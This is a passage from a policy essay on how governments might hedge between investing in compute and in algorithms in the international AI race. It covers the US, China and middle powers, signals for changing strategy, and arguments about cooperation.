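| Only the leader benefits, and leading takes 70 points | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 100, 100 | Mixed at any *p* |
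| Half the budget is too little for either | 90, 40 | 30, 80 | 50, 35 | Compute if *p* is above 0.4, otherwise algorithms |

Two inputs are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, which is the case when the elasticity of substitution is low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* applies this idea to all the inputs to AI. Chips are useless without electricity, data and people, so an AI system is only as strong as its weakest input. A government that accepts this needs to find out which input is scarcest now and spend more on it, and does not need to forecast which one will decide AI leadership.

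Whether the leader takes everything depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior security officials, contrasts gradual gains with abrupt ones that could make a small lead decisive. The original example, in which every point counts, applies if gains are gradual. If they are abrupt, a country may need to pass some threshold before its rival does.

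The table supports the common argument that a winner-takes-all race is a reason to bet everything on one approach, but only for a country that needs an excellent result to win. The mix never wins if 80 points are necessary, but it always wins if the rival is weak and 70 are enough. So in such a race, a country that is well behind should gamble on one approach, while a comfortable leader should hedge.

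The risk of making both efforts too small is greatest for training frontier models, which requires a minimum number of chips in one place. In the last row of the table, putting everything into compute beats the mix in both futures.

### What to buy first

A government should prioritize measures that would be useful whether compute or algorithms decide frontier AI leadership, and that it can stop or redirect cheaply.

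| Measure | If compute decides | If algorithms decide | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rivals' and domestic models | Useful | Useful | Easy |
| Security for model secrets | Protects the product of large training runs | Protects the methods | Easy |
| Adoption in the economy and armed forces | Useful | Useful | Slow, but seldom necessary |
| Data-centre sites and power | Very useful | Useful for experiments and inference | Fairly easy, as other industries need power |
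| Researchers | Useful | Very useful | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild |
| Agreements for access to foreign compute | Very useful | Useful | Depends on the contract |
| Chips | Very useful | Useful | Costly, as newer chips reduce their value |

Adopting AI well may be the most neglected hedge. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

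### The compute leader

American companies make most of the country's investment in AI, and they have bet on compute. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. A few billion dollars of public money for more chips would add little to that, so the US government can hedge better by paying for what companies neglect.

The obvious places to start are testing and security for model secrets, followed by policies to attract researchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends more visas for skilled workers and individual vetting of Chinese scientists in place of sweeping security holds. These changes would strengthen a state's bet on algorithms at little public cost, but they would also require better security, because researchers take methods with them when they change employers or countries.

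Power is also a good investment for the leader, because chips can be added later to a site that already has permits and a grid connection. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to speed up permits for data centres and identify federal land for them. The plan leaves companies to decide which chips to buy and when.

Exporting chips is harder to reverse. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends that the United States keep the most powerful data centres at home and in its closest allies' countries, while supplying partners with less. Under an agreement announced in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has five million or more AI chips, so each year's imports would equal about a tenth of the US stock. Washington could not easily recover chips already delivered,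 but if it approved exports one year at a time, it could stop further deliveries.

The leader can also prepare for coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient instead of relying entirely on being first to reach *artificial general intelligence*, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities. According to JPMorganChase, the strategy includes limiting the harm if an adversary gains a military advantage from AI.

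### A challenger short of chips

China's position is different because it can't buy as many advanced chips as it wants. If only the leader benefits, and China would lose any contest decided by compute, it should prepare for algorithms to be decisive, since it can win only in that case. But if compute and algorithms are complements, one more chip may be worth more to China than one more researcher, because chips are its weakest input.

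China can partly hedge between compute and algorithms by running many tests on small models and reserving a pool of chips for the few ideas that need a large one. According to Lenfle, RAND's research found that the value of extra parallel trials falls quickly after three or four, so the pool need not support every lab's favourite idea at once. Lending chips to a pool is also easy to reverse, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build and is useful mainly if compute decides AI leadership. China may still need the factory, because it cannot count on foreign suppliers.

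China already has much of what would help it whether compute or algorithms decide AI leadership. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cites a projection that China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with roughly 40,000 in the United States. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as a bet on spreading AI through the economy, which would also help in either case.

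Once a Chinese lab publishes a method, rivals can use it permanently. Delaying publication keeps the option of an exclusive advantage. But Chinese labs have improved partly by testing and adopting each other's published methods, so secrecy could slow the research it is meant to protect. A sensible compromise would be to share unusually large improvements only among domestic labs at first, though methods known to several companies are hard to keep secret for long.

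The H200 chips that Nvidia customers reportedly have stockpiled in Hong Kong are also a real option, because Beijing could approve their import if Chinese chips fall short. The option loses value every year as newer chips appear.

### Middle powers

Few other countries could lead in either compute or algorithms. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes full self-sufficiency as impossible for most of them and defines sovereignty as having real choices over infrastructure, models and partners. For these countries, the main risk is depending on one supplier or being unable to use good models.

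The European Union has chosen to build more compute. RCR Wireless' *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* reports that €20 billion of public money will support four or five *gigafactories*, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have more chips than OpenAI needed for GPT-4, but training a frontier model could take millions by 2030, and all the gigafactories together would have at most 500,000. If the aim is to compete at the frontier, the programme risks spreading too little money over too many sites. It makes more sense as capacity for running models and doing research, which would be useful whether compute or algorithms decide leadership. The EU could also build the sites in stages, and buy chips for each one only when the previous one was busy.

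Europe has built shared supercomputers successfully before. BCG contrasts LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, which researchers and small companies can book today, with Gaia-X, a plan for an independent European cloud that stalled in committees.

Japan's GENIAC programme subsidises compute for domestic model developers, who have to meet delivery milestones. This supports both compute and algorithms, and the government can stop paying a developer that falls behind. A Japanese state-backed fund also bought JSR, which makes the light-sensitive coatings that every advanced chip factory needs, for $6 billion in 2024. The purchase gives Japan some leverage if compute decides AI leadership, but Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* points out its limits. When Japan restricted exports of these coatings and two other chemicals in 2019, South Korea found suppliers in Belgium,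 the United States and Taiwan.

South Korea has favoured buying chips quickly. Its government promised to secure 10,000 within a year for a national computing centre, and a wider programme with companies covers more than 250,000. RCR Wireless argues that buying chips directly suits an industry with short hardware generations, while grant programmes follow the slower budget year. But a state that buys quickly has less time to learn what kind of chip will be most useful.

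The Emirates' agreement with the United States would bring in as many chips each year as the EU's gigafactories would have in total, but it depends on continued American approval. A country that relies on foreign compute can reduce this risk by signing shorter agreements with more than one supplier and keeping enough capacity at home for its most important services. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) proposes *digital embassies*, which extend a country's access to AI infrastructure beyond its borders under agreed rules, though these rules would help only as long as the host honoured them.

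Training a national model is harder to justify by the resulting model alone. According to Tech Policy Press, Switzerland's open model, Apertus, provides less capability but more independence than spending a similar amount on commercial models would. The project may also give Switzerland a team that can quickly adapt the next important method. For most middle powers, though, testing, adoption and access are better first investments because they are valuable whoever leads.

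### Signals for changing course

A state needs rules for when to change its hedge. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans to events, whatever they expect of AI. But a government that reacts to every surprising release could keep changing course for little reason. It can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a change.

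In the invented example, a government that starts out thinking compute and algorithms are equally likely to decide leadership should switch from the mix to compute alone only after seeing evidence at least twice as likely if compute decides as if algorithms do. To switch to algorithms alone, it would need evidence at least 4.5 times as likely if algorithms decide as if compute does. Different payoffs would change these ratios, but a single surprising model would seldom be enough evidence to justify either switch.

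| Signal | Latest evidence | Shift towards compute | Shift towards algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far Chinese models trail | Seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Over 14 months for several releases | Under 4 months for several releases |
| US lead in compute | 7- to 13-fold | Growing towards 17-fold | Shrinking towards 3-fold |
| First lab to reach a major new ability | American labs with a lot of compute | The same labs keep doing it | A lab with few chips does it, and richer labs need months to copy it |
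| AI's ability to invent training methods | 15% of a human method's gain in one test | Close to 100% on several tasks | Little improvement |
| Savings from new methods | Mixed results from small and medium-sized models | Savings grow with scale | Savings are equal or smaller at scale |

The lag thresholds come from the range in Epoch AI's record, and the compute-lead thresholds come from Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030. Neither group proposed them as triggers. A government should also rule out other causes before acting on a crossed threshold. Better defences against distillation could lengthen the lag, and smuggled chips could shorten it, even if the contributions of compute and algorithms stayed the same.

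Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would help, though they set no thresholds. *National Inference Compute* is the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. *Compute Mobilization Latency* is the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A rival with low latency could quickly gather scattered chips into one large project.

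A state can also track slower changes. JPMorganChase argues that China's grid capacity and the pace of American permitting reform will shape the frontier race years before any benchmark shows the effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants monthly figures on how many AI researchers the major labs employ and how many move between countries. A government can also ask its own labs what limits their progress. It has reason to buy more compute if researchers face long queues for chips, or to hire researchers or fix the power supply if chips sit idle.

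### The case against hedging

The main objection to hedging is that a lead in compute may grow by itself. CNAS argues that the country with the most compute can train the best models, run them at scale and do the experiments that produce better methods. Each advantage supports the others. On this view, a state that moves money from compute to algorithms gives up compounding gains for methods that its rivals will soon copy.

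This is a good reason for a state that already leads in compute to keep most of its money there, but a weaker reason to put all of it there. The hedges that matter most to such a state, such as testing models and protecting methods, cost little compared with hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres. They also protect the state's investment in compute, because a rival that steals a finished model or the method behind it does not need the chips that produced it.

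Another objection is that parallel efforts waste resources. The economics article *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that uncertainty justifies some duplication but shows, in a simple model, that competing firms may do too much of it. In AI, several companies may already be testing the same ideas in secret. A government should therefore pay for approaches that differ from its companies' own, and stop funding extra trials once they add little.

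Hedging can also become an excuse not to choose. Every ministry and region can claim a share of a mixed strategy, which may leave the state with several projects that are all too small. In *Tech Edge*, Featherston (2026) argues that the United States should compete across the full range of technologies. A very large economy may be able to afford that, but most countries can't. A smaller state does better to hedge with a few measures, each large enough to be useful, and to write down when it will end each one.

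### Whether lasting uncertainty favours cooperation

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, goes further in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, concluding that no state can be justifiably confident of winning. He expects states to remain uncertain about whether compute will be a strong bottleneck, what their rivals have invented or stolen, and which weapons AI will make possible. Even well-founded confidence in victory could be dangerous for the state that had it, because a rival that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones.

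Drexler thinks states should use this shared uncertainty to cooperate. They could start with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive uses of AI while keeping their current positions, and move to larger agreements later. He is more confident about the long run, when he expects advanced AI to produce so much that rivals could all gain from an agreement.

But uncertainty can also push states towards conflict. Pruet and colleagues warn that preventive war becomes more attractive when a country fears its opponent may be about to gain a decisive advantage. A country that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack. Drexler's argument therefore works best if both sides doubt that they can win and neither expects sudden defeat. He also acknowledges that what one state considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. For example, a government's reserve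 of power and chips, built as a precaution, could alarm its rival.

An agreement would also be harder to verify if algorithms decide leadership. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but a limit on compute would constrain a country less as secret methods let it do more with each chip. This is a serious problem for a treaty that tries to fix the balance between the two countries, but a smaller one for Drexler's early steps. Joint research on how to check what a data centre is doing would cost little, and either side could leave at any time. The results would help to enforce an agreement, or to monitor a rival without one.
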